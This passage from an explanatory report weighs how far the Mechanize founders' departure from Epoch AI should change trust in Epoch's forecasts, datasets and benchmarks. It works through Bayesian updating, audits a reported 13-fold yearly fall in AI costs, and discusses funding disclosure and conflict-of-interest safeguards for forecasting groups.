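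The clearest change after the launch was in the topics the founders covered. Their essay *Life after work* leaves out Barnett's earlier warning about expropriation and revolution. A single omission doesn't prove much, since Barnett may have changed his mind or the founders may have thought the risk too remote to discuss. But it resembles what Lin and McNichols found at the banks, where analysts were most generous about things that would take years to check.

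A financial stake could also make it harder for the founders to revise their forecasts. The evidence since April 2025 points towards earlier automation, but founders who have defended their company by saying that superintelligence is far away would have a reason not to admit this. It's unclear whether Erdil or Besiroglu has changed his dates, so nobody can yet tell whether the stake has had this effect.

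### What did Dwarkesh Patel disclose?

Patel owned part of Mechanize when he interviewed Erdil and Besiroglu for about three hours. The written introduction to the interview, *AGI is still 30 years away*, includes the words "disclosure - I’m an angel investor", meaning someone who puts their own money into a young company. At the start of the recording, Patel told listeners that his guests had been running Epoch and were launching Mechanize, but he didn't mention his investment, so people who only listened may not have known about it.

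The page also lists the episode's sponsors, including Google, which hired Besiroglu the following year, and Scale, which sells training data to AI laboratories.

Patel challenged his guests' forecasts. He reacted to Erdil's date of 2045 with "Wow", asked why automation should take so long after two years of rapid progress, and used METR's time horizons to argue for an earlier date. He also pressed them to say what would change their minds. His questions prompted Erdil's prediction about booking flights and Besiroglu's test with a new video game, which are among the few short-term claims outsiders can use to check the founders' views.

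Patel's investment is more likely to have affected whom he invited. A long interview on a popular podcast is valuable publicity for a start-up that needs to hire engineers. But Patel had good reasons to invite Erdil and Besiroglu anyway. He had recently interviewed Kokotajlo, who expected AI to advance much faster, and they were among the best-informed people who expected slower progress. Patel also knew people with very different forecasts. He had shared an office with Aschenbrenner, whom he called "our friend Leopold" during the interview.

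He also did not promote Mechanize's goal uncritically afterwards. His later essay with Trammell warned that full automation, which the company wants to bring about, could make incomes far more unequal. His written disclosure was clear, but he could easily have said the same thing aloud.

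## How much should the episode change anyone's trust in a forecasting group?

A reader can trust a forecasting group to get its numbers right, to choose its topics without a slant, or to do work that nobody will use against the reader's aims. A group can deserve one kind of trust but not another. For example, a group that carefully measured every benefit of AI but none of the harms would produce accurate numbers on a badly slanted choice of topics.

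The Mechanize launch is almost no evidence about the accuracy of Epoch's work. People who want AI sooner still need to know how much computing power a model used, and a financial motive could push a forecast of AI's arrival in either direction. The launch is slightly better evidence about how Epoch chose its topics, because Besiroglu was its associate director and presumably helped choose them. Sevilla had provided more useful evidence three months earlier, when he wrote that Epoch's managers had decided not to work on measuring AI's risks. That was already a reason not to take Epoch's silence about a danger as a sign that the danger is small.

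The launch matters most to people who give Epoch money or share unpublished findings with it. Many in the AI safety community wanted AI development to be safer or slower, but the founders used skills they had developed at Epoch to try to speed it up. People who only download Epoch's public data have much less reason to care, since AI companies could always download the same data.

### How big an update?

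A reader of Epoch AI's mission statement on LessWrong wondered how much to "update" after "not one, but three members of staff" made what the reader considered a terrible decision. To update is to change a probability in response to evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change.

Here, a "slanted" group is one whose published work regularly makes fast AI development look better than the evidence warrants. To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose a reader starts with a 10% chance that Epoch is slanted, and that 30% of slanted groups and 10% of even-handed ones lose staff to a company like Mechanize within a few years.

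In a hypothetical set of 100 such groups, 10 are slanted, and 3 of those have a departure like this. Of the 90 even-handed groups, 9 also have one. Since 3 of the 12 groups with a departure are slanted, a reader who learns of a departure would raise their estimate of the chance of slant from 10% to 25%.

The answer depends on how much more likely the departure is from a slanted group, which was three times in this example:

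| How many times as likely from a slanted group | Chance of slant after the launch |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 14% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 10 | 53% |

Arguments about what the launch proves are mostly about the left-hand column. A critic can say that an even-handed group would rarely make someone with the founders' aims its associate director, and would not publicly wish the founders luck. A defender can say that a group that deliberately hires people with different views will see them leave for different kinds of work, as when Hobbhahn left Epoch to start a safety organisation.

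The defender has the better argument. AI companies want people who understand AI trends, and they have hired them from many kinds of organizations. Karnofsky and Carlsmith both left Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety, and went to Anthropic. If even a safety funder loses people to AI companies, such departures can't be much rarer at even-handed groups than at slanted ones. A factor between 1 and 2 seems reasonable, which would leave the chance of slant at 18% or less.

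The reader on LessWrong also gave too much weight to the fact that three people left. They left together to start one company, so their departures are much closer to one piece of evidence than to three. If they had left separately and for unrelated reasons, a factor of three for each departure would multiply to 27 and raise the chance of slant to 75%.

Checking Epoch's work can easily outweigh the evidence from the episode. Suppose that after Mechanize's launch a reader sees a 25% chance that the work is slanted, then examines some of Epoch's estimates and finds that the mistakes don't lean in any direction. If an even-handed group is five times as likely as a slanted one to produce that result, the chance of slant drops to about 6%, lower than it was before the launch.

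### What can an outsider check?

Datasets are the easiest to check. Anyone can pick 20 models from Epoch's database, look up the developers' papers and recalculate the training compute. For recent models whose developers publish little, an outsider can check Epoch's reasoning but not its estimate.

A model estimate, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, combines data with assumptions. Outsiders can change the assumptions and see whether the estimate changes, sometimes without the original authors' help. Epoch's researchers found the mistake in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper using data they had extracted from a chart. Others have challenged Epoch's estimate of algorithmic progress, and Ho accepted much of the criticism.

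Nobody can check a judgemental forecast like Erdil's date of 2045 until that date is close. Outsiders can check the arithmetic and the forecaster's record on shorter-term questions, but they could easily miss a slant in the judgement that connects the two. The launch should therefore affect trust in these forecasts more than trust in the database. Each forecast also reflects its author's views. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) describes the newsletter as commentary that doesn't necessarily represent Epoch's views, so a reader can distrust Erdil's forecast without distrusting a colleague's.

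Private benchmarks are hard to check because outsiders can't see the problems. Epoch published only 12 of FrontierMath's original 350 problems. On 11 May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released the corrected version a month later. People had been quoting FrontierMath scores for a year and a half by then, and almost nobody outside Epoch and OpenAI could have found the errors.

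This is the largest known error in Epoch's work, and it looks like an ordinary human mistake. Someone who worried only about the staff's opinions would have missed it.

The Epoch Capabilities Index could be a good summary of test scores and still lead to bad forecasts of how much real work AI can do. People have used the index to extrapolate METR's time horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the results with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI had measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

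Epoch AI's private advice is the hardest to check, because its *General Disclaimer of Consulting Services* forbids clients to refer publicly to the work without written permission. If Epoch told an investor something different from what it told the public, outsiders probably wouldn't find out.

### Auditing one number

In September 2026 Epoch reported that the cost of a given level of AI performance was falling 13-fold a year. Within days, technology sites and the economist Alex Tabarrok, in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026), repeated the figure. It is worth auditing because many people will rely on it.

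*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) uses scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, and the cost of running the models. For example, in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) explains how the researchers worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score on each benchmark at different dates. The price fell by about 47% a quarter. After four quarters, about 8% (0.53⁴) of the original price is left, a 13-fold fall.

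The price in the GPQA example fell much faster than average. Tabarrok puts the drop at roughly 725-fold, while the average rate of 13-fold a year would give only about 47-fold over the same 18 months. The example is real, but a reader who remembers it instead of the average will expect prices to fall far too fast.

The calculation is simple enough for an outsider to rebuild without Epoch's code. It needs the models' scores, their prices and the amount of text they generated for each question. The amount of text is the hardest to get, because somebody has to run the models.

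Neither Epoch AI's October newsletter nor Tabarrok gave a margin of error for the rate at which AI prices have fallen. The period is also unclear. Roodman and Bye wrote that prices had fallen at this rate for five years but that they had measured the last three, while Roodman's report dates the trend from 2023. The claim that AI is getting cheaper faster than any earlier technology is less certain than the rate itself, because Epoch's chart compares about five years of AI prices with 21 years of DNA sequencing and 81 years of electricity, and averages over long periods smooth out short bursts.

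TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) pointed out that the 13-fold fall doesn't describe the average price, so a customer who always buys the newest model won't see their bill fall that much. Developers may also train small, cheap models on questions that resemble well-known tests, which would make the price of a given test score fall faster than the price of useful work.

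**Funder.** In January 2026 Epoch listed the cost of running AI among the topics it was ready to study if someone paid. Its funding page lists no client or dedicated grant for this research, so general donations probably covered it, and most of those come from Open Philanthropy. Epoch owns AI and semiconductor shares, so it has a financial stake in the subject. But it's hard to see which finding would have benefited it, because falling prices attract customers but also let rivals undercut the leading companies.

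A month before Epoch's report, *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, by the software company CatalystNeuro, estimated that a given level of performance cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier. The estimate used cost data from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so it didn't depend on Epoch's measurements. CatalystNeuro also found that costs were falling at an increasing rate, which could explain why it estimated a faster fall over one year than Epoch's average over three.

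Readers can therefore rely on Epoch to tell them whether AI is getting cheaper by 10% a year or tenfold, but not yet whether the rate is 13-fold or 30-fold. Neither conclusion depends on what anyone at Epoch thinks about accelerating AI.

### What has Epoch changed since April 2025?

Epoch AI now discloses more about where its money comes from than it did in early 2025, when it listed donations above $100,000 and six organisations it worked with. By November 2026 it had lowered the donation threshold to $70,000 and listed 13 clients and partners, including two investment firms. It may omit contracts under $30,000, and it does not say how much clients paid.

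Without the missing amounts, nobody can work out how much Epoch depends on AI companies. In its 2025 impact report, Epoch AI (2026) reported raising $10.3 million from donors and collaborators that year. The 2025 donations on its funding page add up to almost $10 million. The difference of about $350,000 would have to include 13 commissioned projects, a grant from Schmidt Sciences and every small donation. That seems too little, so the two pages probably count money differently.

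Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is clearer about its funding. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. The figures are uncomfortable for an evaluator, but readers can judge them for themselves. Epoch could easily publish the equivalent percentages for its own revenue.

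Epoch has also had its own board since it became independent of its fiscal sponsor in early 2025. In January 2026 its members were Sevilla, Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and María de la Lama. Sevilla and de la Lama also run Epoch from day to day, and Davidson had advised it while working for its main funder. Even if they are excellent board members, a board with more outsiders would be better placed to question the managers about a conflict of interest.

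Epoch AI has made several promises about contracts with AI companies. It adopted new rules on benchmarks after the FrontierMath affair. Before taking on a project, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that donors don't subsidise its clients. In June 2025 it was considering whether to test models before their release, but worried that confidentiality agreements would stop it from sharing the results.

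Editorial independence protects a report's conclusions better than it protects the choice of topic. Google DeepMind commissioned Epoch's report *AI in 2030*, and there is no sign that DeepMind influenced the conclusions. But Epoch might have studied something else that year if DeepMind hadn't paid for the report.

Epoch has published much less about its staff. Sevilla wrote after the launch that Epoch was "not a company incubator", but that it was natural for people to leave and start things. He said Epoch might negotiate a deal "at a fair price" if they wanted to make money from work they had done there. The funding page doesn't mention staff members' own investments, outside jobs or plans to start companies. Rules about these would be the most relevant to Mechanize, but if Epoch has any, they are internal and outsiders can't see them.

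### Did people stop using Epoch's data?

Epoch counted 107 notable mentions in media and reports in 2025, twice as many as the year before. Its impact report highlights four, but the International Energy Agency and *AI 2027* both cited Epoch before Mechanize existed. The other two are better evidence of continued trust in Epoch. The Financial Times used its work in July 2025, and the US Federal Reserve did in October. Epoch also advised the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office that year.

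People who worry about AI risk also kept using Epoch's work. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, took the recent rate of software progress from Epoch's index for a new forecasting model. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy said that his organisation's analysis of AI timelines often used numbers from Epoch's reports. Epoch chose these testimonials, so they don't show how many people stopped using its work. But Leong, who had strongly criticised the departures, still relied on Epoch.

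Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) is a good example of how to use the data carefully. It republishes Epoch's scores with a note that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

Continued use of Epoch's data is weak evidence that the data is accurate, since much of it has no real substitute. But it does suggest that most users relied on Epoch for numbers and didn't need its staff to share their aims.

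### Which safeguards are worth the cost?

A forecasting group could require staff to tell it when they start planning a company or discussing a job elsewhere. This would mainly protect the choice of research topics, because managers could stop someone from steering work towards a future business. The founders' work on GATE, for example, came out less than a month before Mechanize launched, and readers would probably have liked to know about the plan.

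Rules that cover only current jobs would miss cases like this. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, asks in its standard whether evaluators "simultaneously work" for the company they are assessing. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that someone with a job offer can truthfully answer no. METR answered no for its assessment of Anthropic even though one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

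People may hide their plans if they expect to lose their job for admitting them, so a milder rule would help. American heart associations let experts with ties to a drug company discuss treatment guidelines but not vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, a forecaster with plans for a start-up could keep doing research while a colleague decided what to publish.

**Limits on reusing unpublished work** would protect funders and colleagues who don't want to help a company by accident. A group can enforce them for a dataset or a set of benchmark problems, but not for skills people have learned, such as how to write a good problem. Strict limits would also hinder organisations like Apollo Research. Epoch could instead publish the work so that no former employee had a private advantage, but then every AI company could use it.

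**Disclosing investments** helps readers judge whether a forecast or a choice of topic might be biased, and has few drawbacks beyond some loss of privacy. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, quotes a useful test from METR's policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust" after reading the full details. But disclosure doesn't remove the bias. *Transformer*, a publication that covers AI, goes further for serious conflicts. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* bars a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company from directly covering that company.

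**Having several groups measure the same thing** is the best protection for accuracy, and it also lets one group study topics that another leaves out. It does not stop AI companies from using the results, and it would train more people they might hire.

The groups also have to be separate in practice. If two groups each have a 10% chance of being slanted, the chance that both are is 1% if their slants are unrelated, but it could be close to 10% if they share funders, staff and data. Bak-Coleman shows that many AI evaluators share funders, and that staff move freely between the evaluators, the charities that fund them and the AI companies. METR's assessment of Anthropic also relied on a version of Epoch's index, so the two groups' findings aren't fully independent.

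Copying everything Epoch does would be expensive, since it spent $5 million in 2025 and had 21 full-time staff. But a funder could pay for second opinions on the ten or so most-cited numbers. One author produced CatalystNeuro's estimate of falling prices, using another company's data.
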